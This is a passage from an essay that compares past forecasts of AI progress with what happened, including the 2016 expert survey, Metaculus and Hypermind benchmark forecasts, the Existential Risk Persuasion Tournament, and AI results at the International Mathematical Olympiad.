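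Levermore had scored the same answers three months before Alexander. A task counts as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared what AI had done by February 2023 with what researchers had expected to be feasible by February 2022. He estimated that they had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had done 10.

Levermore first gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Two days later he changed his mind about two tasks, deciding that AI had not met the StarCraft task but had met the task of explaining game moves, and the score rose to 0.21. The whole increase comes from the explanation task, because his method gave StarCraft a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met.

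Levermore and Alexander also disagreed about the history essay, which Levermore counted as unmet and Alexander as met in 2023. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader had ChatGPT write an essay about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9. Counting the task as met would raise Levermore's count of met tasks to 11 and worsen the score to 0.24, because researchers would have been too cautious about one more task.

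Levermore shifted all the forecasts together and found no overall bias. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26, and making every wait 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. Shifts of 1.2 times also worsened it, to 0.25 and 0.24.

### Games late, text and code early

Forecasts can be unbiased overall even if they are too early for some tasks and too late for others. Levermore noted that text generation and coding had progressed faster than researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly. Interpolating between the median answers shows how large these differences were.

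| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by early 2023 | Judged met by Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Answering questions, writing, explaining and coding | 6 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else (images, speech, music, mathematics and so on) | 13 | 2.9 | 4 |

Researchers expected AI to achieve about three of the seven game tasks, and it achieved one, poker. They expected it to achieve one or two of the six text and coding tasks, and it achieved five. People who argue from Go would predict the opposite, since games have the clearest scores of all the tasks on the list.

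The numbers are small, though. If the seven games were independent, a result of one or none would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But they are not independent, because one new method can win several games. The text tasks are even less independent. According to Alexander, ChatGPT alone met five of the survey's tasks when it came out in November 2022, so the forecasters may have made one large error about language models rather than five separate errors about text.

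### Feasible and done

Part of the games result may come from the scoring. Respondents forecast what laboratories *could* do, but Levermore could only check what they had done and announced. He acknowledged that this probably made his count too low. The problem is worst for tasks that nobody with money is attempting, such as beating the world's best Angry Birds player, which would earn very little. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build systems that write text and code, and they published the results.

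The clearest example is StarCraft, where DeepMind's program AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019 but did not consistently beat the very best. It also did not play from screen video, which the task required, and DeepMind had limited how fast it could act so that it would not win on speed alone. A laboratory that removed the limit and added a system for reading the screen might well have met the milestone, but none seems to have tried. The Atari verdict is also arguable, because DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on 57 Atari games in 2020, but the survey's milestone covered all Atari games.

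If Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task were all feasible by early 2023, games would have 4 successes against 3.3 expected, and there would be no shortfall. The finding that games came late therefore depends on counting these three tasks as failures, when they may have been feasible even though nobody had done them.

This explanation fits Angry Birds less well, because people did keep trying. Researchers held a competition for Angry Birds programs at a major AI conference, with a match against humans. Humans were still undefeated in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quoted the organisers as saying that no program based on deep learning had even reached the semi-finals, and that the best programs were not close to good human players. Most of them looked for a good shot with the current bird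 and did not plan ahead. The entrants had far less money than DeepMind, so their failures don't prove that the task was infeasible, but they do suggest that it was harder than researchers had assumed.

The board game Stratego, which was not in the survey, shows how quickly AI can beat top players at a neglected game. Players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are, so searching ahead takes a great deal of computation. DeepMind published a Stratego program in 2022. In 2026 a program built by a team from four American universities beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). It used a second neural network to guess the hidden pieces. The team did not need a large company's budget, but it did need a new idea, so neglect only partly explains the four years between the two programs.

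Three of the seven tasks also differed from the chess and Go matches by limiting how much a program could practise. Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime, and estimated when a program could win with only as much practice as a human gets. The Stratego program needed 163 million games. Programs became very strong at games by practising far more than people can, so slow progress on the limited-practice tasks is better evidence of how efficiently machines learn than of how well they eventually play.

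Neglect is a poor explanation for the robotics tasks. A machine that folds laundry as fast as a shop worker would have obvious buyers.

### The 2022 repeat

In the summer of 2022, Grace's group asked the same questions again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 researchers answered. The group kept all the old tasks, including any that AI had already done. The new answers led Alexander to doubt that the 2016 researchers had known much after all.

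In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a World Series champion, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this milestone in 2027. Respondents also expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander dates this to 2021. They might have assumed that a question about the future could not concern something already done. But Alexander also found forecasts that were too late for tasks AI had not yet done. ChatGPT achieved five of these within four months of the survey's close, while the median forecasts for them had ranged from four to ten years.

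Alexander counted nine tasks that came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that came later. No task could have been late yet, because he was writing in June 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024. Respondents had given eight of the nine early tasks less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, which is better evidence than the lack of late ones.

His explanation is that researchers give a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If a fairly hard task is done in 2023, someone who always says it is six years away will be off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. The median shift in forecast dates between the surveys was three years. Repeating the same wait would have moved the dates six years later, while forecasting fixed dates would have left them unchanged, apart from new information.

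The 2016 answers also look like rough guesses. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer was exactly ten years. Answers also changed with how the question was worded. Researchers asked for dates expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into groups by about 2020, while those asked for probabilities put the chance at only 50% by 2026.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were nearly right about how many tasks AI would achieve, but their judgments about which ones added almost nothing to their accuracy. Their forecasts averaged 29%, and 10 of the 32 tasks were met. Giving every task a 29% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.22, practically the same as the researchers' 0.21. Four of the eight tasks they rated at 50% or more were met, compared with six of the other 24, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in five. Levermore had some evidence that the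 researchers knew which tasks would come first, because their score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. But he reported only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

The 2016 respondents may have got the total right by luck, as Alexander suspected. Similar researchers who answered the same questions six years later were much too cautious. The error in one survey year is therefore a poor guide to the error in another, even for the same tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues see signs that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions they asked.

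The contrast between games and other tasks has held up better than the forecasts' overall accuracy. Six of the median dates forecast in 2022 have now passed. Four were for non-game tasks (image grouping, Python, essays and simple factual questions), and AI had met all four before those dates. The other two were for games, Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft (2025), and no published result seems to show AI meeting either.

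### Ten years on

By the summer of 2026, the median dates of 28 of the 32 original forecasts had passed. This largely removes the censoring problem, in which milestones reached late are missing from the record. Levermore had looked forward to the extra data, but nobody seems to have published a full ten-year scoring.

The median ten-year probabilities add up to an expected 3.6 games and 9.4 other tasks achieved by 2026. The answers given in years imply about 5 games and 13 other tasks. Poker is still the only game with an undisputed success, so AI has achieved fewer games than either wording of the question predicted. Among the other tasks, Alexander had counted ten successes by 2023. AI has since made large advances in mathematics, and several tasks that he left open, such as ordinary translation, now look achievable, though they haven't been formally judged. The non-game total has probably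 passed the lower forecast and may have passed the higher one.

The wait for Angry Birds is now at least 2.6 times as long as forecast, and the wait for StarCraft is at least 2.1 times as long. Newer tests may not show whether AI has met the Angry Birds milestone. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests AI models on 34 levels from the game's first chapter, but the survey's milestone requires new levels and a score above the best humans.

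General-purpose models have become better at games they were not built to play. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June, not far from what a ten-year-old might need. The survey's random-game task allows only ten minutes of practice. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with people more directly by giving both the same unfamiliar games, with 21 to 30 students playing each one.

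The largest errors in the survey now concern mathematics. Researchers expected AI to need 35 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for university students. In July 2026 several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI could almost certainly match those entrants, which makes the wait ratio at most 0.3. Researchers expected AI to need 50 years to routinely produce theorems fit for top journals, including choosing what to prove. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, although Planned Obsolescence notes doubts about whether they could write the papers themselves. If that performance counts, the ratio is about 0.2. Researchers expected success at the Putnam far too late, even though it is scored as clearly as any game, and they expected success at Angry Birds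 far too soon.

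## Benchmark scores forecast from 2019 to 2022

Researchers in the 2016 survey forecast when AI would be able to do each task. Three later groups mostly forecast numbers on fixed dates, such as the best score on a mathematics benchmark on 30 June 2022. These score questions largely avoid censoring, because a benchmark has a best score on the closing date however slowly AI has advanced. Two of the groups also forecast numbers other than AI scores, from counts of research papers to the price of hydrogen, so their records can show whether having a clear number to forecast is enough to make people guess too low.

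### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The questions looked ahead by anywhere from about six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's combined forecast at the close of each one.

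To test for bias, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. On some questions, such as those about perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), a lower number meant more progress. Prieto reversed the scale for these questions so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than the crowd expected.

If a crowd's forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the forecasts' percentiles. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual spread of outcomes and an even one. The gap was too small to rule out chance, so the 69 questions together gave no evidence of bias. But the test could easily miss a moderate bias. With 69 independent outcomes, a tendency for progress to be faster than forecast is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 44 outcomes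 fall above the crowd's median, compared with the 34 or 35 expected without bias.

The even spread also hid errors in opposite directions.

| Kind of question | Example | Actual result compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | Best score on an image or text benchmark | Higher |
| Computing power | Combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Lower |
| Research papers | Number of new papers in one branch of machine learning | Lower |
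| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly lower, within chance |

The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in papers and computing power. This contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the economic interval by only two percentage points.

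Prieto doubted that these results show AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, because some of the other measures may have little to do with AI. Most of the 500 fastest supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines don't contain the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers that appear in a given six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they could not measure whatever economic effects followed.

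These doubts weaken the claim that AI's wider effects lagged behind its scores. They do less to weaken the conclusion that a clear measure is not enough to make forecasters too cautious. The number of papers and the combined speed of 500 computers are both easy to measure, and the crowd still overestimated them.

The tournament's forecasts were also generally poor. Prieto used a log score, which rewards forecasters for the probability they placed near the true value. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and did worse than an even spread on about 30% of questions. Some of this was due to overconfidence. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges had been correct,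 outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Forecasts scored no worse on questions with a longer wait between closing and resolution, and no better on questions with more forecasters, so neither factor explained the misses. Every question had at least 25 forecasters, though.

Other checks of Metaculus show no consistent bias. Forecasts by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts on a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias over 34 outcomes. An analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021 found weak evidence that the community had expected *more* progress than occurred. A commenter on the essay *Personal forecasting retrospective* cited that analysis as a reason not to read too much into two spectacular forecasting failures on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

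### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group created MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. The problems require a written answer, so guessing earns almost nothing. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in early 2021. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from high school to professional level. Guessing yields 25%, and experts in each subject would score about 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the language model GPT-3 scored 44% when MMLU appeared in 2020.

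In August 2021 Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores on these and two other benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Place in the forecast |
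|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the middle, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below the middle, inside the interval |

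Steinhardt concluded that AI capabilities had advanced much faster than forecasters expected, while robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate interference, had advanced more slowly than expected. Only one of the four benchmarks, the image benchmark, tested robustness, so there is little evidence for the second claim. Still, that benchmark had as clear a score as the other three, and progress on it was slower than forecast.

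The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because scores started near the bottom of an S-shaped curve. The actual gain was over seven times the forecast gain in percentage points but about four times in log-odds, which is still a very large error. On MMLU, where scores started in the middle of the curve, the actual gain was about 1.8 times the forecast gain on either scale.

The MATH result also depended on timing. Google announced its mathematical language model Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. The previous best score was about 7%. Forecasters had predicted 12.7%, so if Google had waited until July, this famous example of underestimation would have been a small overestimate for that year.

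Treating the forecasts as dates gives a steadier measure. The same group predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so its central forecasts passed 50% shortly before June 2025, nearly four years after the contest began. The actual wait was less than one year, which gives a wait ratio of about 0.2. Delaying Google's announcement by a day or even a few months would hardly change that ratio.

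#### Were the forecasters to blame?

Steinhardt considered whether the group had done a bad job. The pay was low, about $80 per person per benchmark. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made the group look more certain than it was. And forecasters who usually work on geopolitics might have known too little about AI.

The limit on how wide forecasts could be probably matters for MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented that with a freer choice of width the MMLU result might have fallen inside the 90% interval, and he gave this a 40% chance for his own forecast. For MATH, he thought a score of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

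Steinhardt had also commissioned a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. He paid them about $2,500, and they could enter any distribution they liked. They gave roughly a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that score in 2022. Low pay and a poor website therefore can't account for most of the error on MATH.

A change of method explains more. When the benchmark came out, its creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and wrote that substantial progress would need new algorithms if the trend continued. The early scores came from models that answered without working through the problem. By 2022 researchers had learned to make a model write out its reasoning and to take its most common answer over many attempts at each problem. Google combined these techniques with extra training on mathematical text.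 Developers had thus replaced the method behind the early scores, as Go programmers had done when they adopted Monte Carlo search.

One commenter proposed a better reference class: how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as it did on MATH. The commenter chose this example after seeing the MATH result, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the method requires no knowledge of mathematics or language models, and anyone could have applied it to a full list of benchmarks in 2021. Forecasters who did so would at least have predicted a wider range of scores.

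It is less clear what AI researchers expected at the time. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2021 forecasts were, and was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He believed most researchers expected even less progress than he did, and recalled someone calling MATH pointless because models were so far from solving it. Nobody had registered forecasts that could test this. Sarma and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, but for the first year the evidence about experts was anecdotal.

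#### The second year

In July 2022, after Minerva's score was known, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with the actual scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. By his own account, the Metaculus crowd did marginally better than he did.

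The Hypermind group had a month longer and again missed MMLU badly, with the final result far outside its range. In July its median forecast was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because just combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74%. The group was roughly right on MATH.

Raising every 2023 forecast because the 2022 forecasts had been too low would have improved Hypermind's MMLU forecast but made Steinhardt's MATH forecast worse. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that either forecaster had become reliable, but they do show that adding the first year's error to the next forecast does not always improve it.

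Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could check both. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI set the record with a version of GPT-4 that it had further trained on step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt attributed about 8 points of the gain to this extra training and about 11 to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He had left out the growth in training data, and had not considered that a new record-holder might have had less training specific to mathematics than the old one. These omissions partly cancelled out, so the forecast was more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

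He also changed his view of experts. In 2022 he had thought they were worse than the forecasters, but a year later the AI experts who had registered forecasts looked better. One reason he suggested is that experts who volunteer a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right. Another is that people think harder about a written probability with some money attached than about a casual remark.

#### Where the two benchmarks stand now

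MATH is saturated. Barnett (2021) opened a Metaculus question in December 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the result on 1 January 2025 was 94.8%. The original Hypermind forecast for June 2025 was 52%. MMLU scores were already within four points of expert level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and they no longer separate the leading models either. Forecasters have moved on to harder tests, including those in the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

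Some of the rise in MATH scores depends on which methods are allowed. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, about 15 points above the June record. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores objected that people had taken the test without calculators, and that a program that tries a thousand answers is not solving the problem in the intended sense. Others replied that the Metaculus question did not rule this out. Forecasters who agreed about how capable AI would become could still have made forecasts about 15 points apart if they interpreted the rules differently.

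### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The third set of forecasts comes from a tournament about threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

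The participants went through four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone and then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

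The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about existential risk could persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The study is useful here because two kinds of forecasters answered the same short-term questions, about AI and other technologies, at the same time.

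#### Results on AI benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Three of them concerned the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes.

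| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are probably the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since the probability of any exact score is close to zero. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'. The QuALITY result was close to the experts' median, at about the 57th percentile.

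The experts' underestimates on these benchmarks could be bad luck, but the superforecasters' are harder to explain that way. The three probabilities average 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, while an unbiased group would average around 50% in the long run. If the three results were independent, an unbiased group would average as low as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time, and as low as the experts about 12% of the time. Both of these figures overstate the evidence of bias, because one new language model can raise all three scores at once. Both groups also erred in the same direction, and by more, on the tournament's question about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

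In their first round of forecasts for MATH, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%. Google announced a score of 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken it into account, though some experts may already have heard of it. After learning of the score, the superforecasters raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

Participants knew that earlier forecasters had been too cautious. Before the final forecasts were made, one participant described to the others the first results of Steinhardt's contest, which covered the same benchmark, and took them as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' final forecasts were still much too low. This argument from past errors gave them a reason to raise their forecasts, but no way to work out by how much.

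In 2023, a year before the outcomes were known, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with the latest ones on Metaculus, whose forecasters had another year of information. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. This put the experts ahead, as the final results later did. Both groups looked overconfident, since a 95th percentile should leave only a 5% chance of a higher result.

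Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the following years and found the same order, with superforecasters underestimating the pace of progress the most and AI experts underestimating it by less.

QuALITY has attracted less attention than the other two benchmarks. A small group of forecasters on Metaculus expects the best score on QuALITY's harder questions to be about 97% at the start of 2030, on a scale that deducts marks for wrong answers.

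#### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The same tournament included questions about climate technology. They had numerical targets too, and here the forecasters expected far too much.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

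Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what experts expected. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups overestimated progress, even though these outcomes were as clear as a score on MATH. Having a clear measure therefore does not by itself lead people to underestimate progress, and the supercomputer and paper counts in the Metaculus tournament support this conclusion.

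Superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did on all three AI benchmarks, on the Olympiad, and on the climate questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. This made their forecasts worse than the experts' where the technology moved quickly and better where it stalled. They may have been following a general habit of expecting slow change rather than misjudging AI in particular, and that habit would make forecasts more accurate in most fields.

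Experts were too optimistic about climate technology and somewhat too pessimistic about AI, so no single bias explains their errors. This may be because improvements are easier to attempt in AI. A company has to finance and build a plant to capture more carbon, while a laboratory seeking a higher score on MATH can run its newest model, which it was going to train anyway, on a few thousand problems. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the list includes only two climate technologies.

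Both groups' forecasts of spending on AI look low. They expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Readers of the tournament's report noticed that the experts had begun with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussions. Debate did change minds on this question, and it seems to have moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction. In the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, the crowd had expected too much growth in computing power. Those questions were about supercomputers and chip prices, while this one was about a single company's spending, so "forecasts of computing power" is too broad a class to have one bias.

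#### Simple rules against forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules over all 38 questions. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, failed to beat either rule.

The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend.

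The 38 questions are weak evidence that extending trend lines is a good way to forecast AI, because they also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. MATH was much harder for such rules. In 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend, and the little data available pointed to slow progress. By the autumn of 2022 the score had jumped from about 7% to 50%, and a straight line through that jump would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. The no-change rule would have stayed at 50%. Neither was a sensible forecast for 2024, though superforecasters had started out close to the no-change forecast.

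Across the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts' advantage was therefore specific to the questions on AI benchmarks.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions also had almost no correlation with any of their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The institute tested this by dividing participants into four groups by score and comparing the groups' estimates.

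## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament both made their worst AI forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI systems first reached a gold-medal score there in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

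The Olympiad is more like a game than most mathematical targets are. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) describes the format. Each country sends up to six contestants. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each solution earns up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. The organisers publish the medal thresholds. They also set new problems every year, so a system cannot win by memorising old answers.

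An Olympiad answer is a proof, and somebody has to judge whether it is complete, whereas the rules of Go determine who won a finished game. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. A Go program can also improve by playing against itself, but mathematics has no opponent. Developers can recover some of a game's automatic feedback by having a system write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind entered informally for the 2024 problems, worked this way, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean.

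### Forecasts from 2021 to 2025

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the Olympiad, was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about how suddenly AI would advance. They chose to bet on the Olympiad. Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

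Christiano also stated in advance how much he thought the result should count. Both parties to the bet thought AI was unlikely to win gold, with Christiano giving it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. A gold would therefore be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, while any other result would be about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's. One reader objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky over a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano agreed.

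Some of Christiano's readers were more optimistic. One put the chance of gold at 30%. Another, who had won a silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that existing software could probably solve most geometry problems, and that in a lucky year a program could win gold without solving the hardest problem. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, one trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% soon after the question opened and considered that a bargain. Few people had traded by then, so the price was not much of a consensus, but it turned out to be more accurate than either expert's forecast.

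The tournament participants made their forecasts a few months later. Superforecasters' median date for gold was around 2035, and domain experts' was around 2030. The actual wait from 2022 was three years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was about 0.2 (3/13) for superforecasters and 0.4 (3/8) for domain experts. The domain experts' 8.6% was almost the same as Christiano's figure, though most of them hadn't followed his bet closely enough to have an obvious reason to copy it.

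In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal score. The page for Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a 20-point price rise next to a comment linking to a leaked report, and a 30-point rise next to one linking to the announcement. The price was 69% that day, which suggests it was 40% or lower before the news. It later rose to about 85%.

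| Forecast made | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| June to October 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| July 2024, after the silver score | Manifold | 69% | 0.10 |
| Later peak | Manifold | 85% | 0.02 |
| Just before the 2025 result | Manifold | 26% to 40% | 0.55 to 0.36 |

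The error shrank a great deal between 2022 and the peak, then grew again in the last months. Commenters disagree about the price just before the result, but all say it had fallen. Traders had reason to be less confident, because language models had done badly that spring on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of similar difficulty, where the best could solve two of the six problems. No company had said it would enter, either. In the discussion under *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), on a forum for Lean users, one member reported that the AlphaProof team was not interested in competing, since gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure. He added that this could be a bluff.

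Traders therefore had to forecast whether a result would be made public as well as whether an AI could achieve it. The Angry Birds and StarCraft milestones in the 2016 survey had the same problem. Epoch AI avoided it with a conditional forecast a few days before the contest, giving AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released the results.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a statement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who said that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

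Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the system was a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model. It also wrote in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. This time the Olympiad's own coordinators graded the answers, and Dawn quoted the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he also said that the organisation could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

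The threshold for gold was 35 points, and 67 students reached it. The exam was also easier than usual. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen rated the five problems that the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Only one earlier exam in that period had five problems rated 25 or below.

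If the third problem had been as hard as usual, both systems might have solved only four problems, for 28 points. They might still have won gold, because a harder paper also lowers the students' scores, which lowers the threshold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025. Luck with the problems could have moved the date of the first AI gold by a year in either direction, but not to 2035.

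In 2024, AI was one point short of gold. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each scored 42 out of 42, as did seven of the 666 students. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded its solutions and that the rules forbade any human help during the test. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four also got full marks.

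### How the rules changed the answer

People who asked whether AI would "win gold" meant several different things, and in July 2025 their questions came apart.

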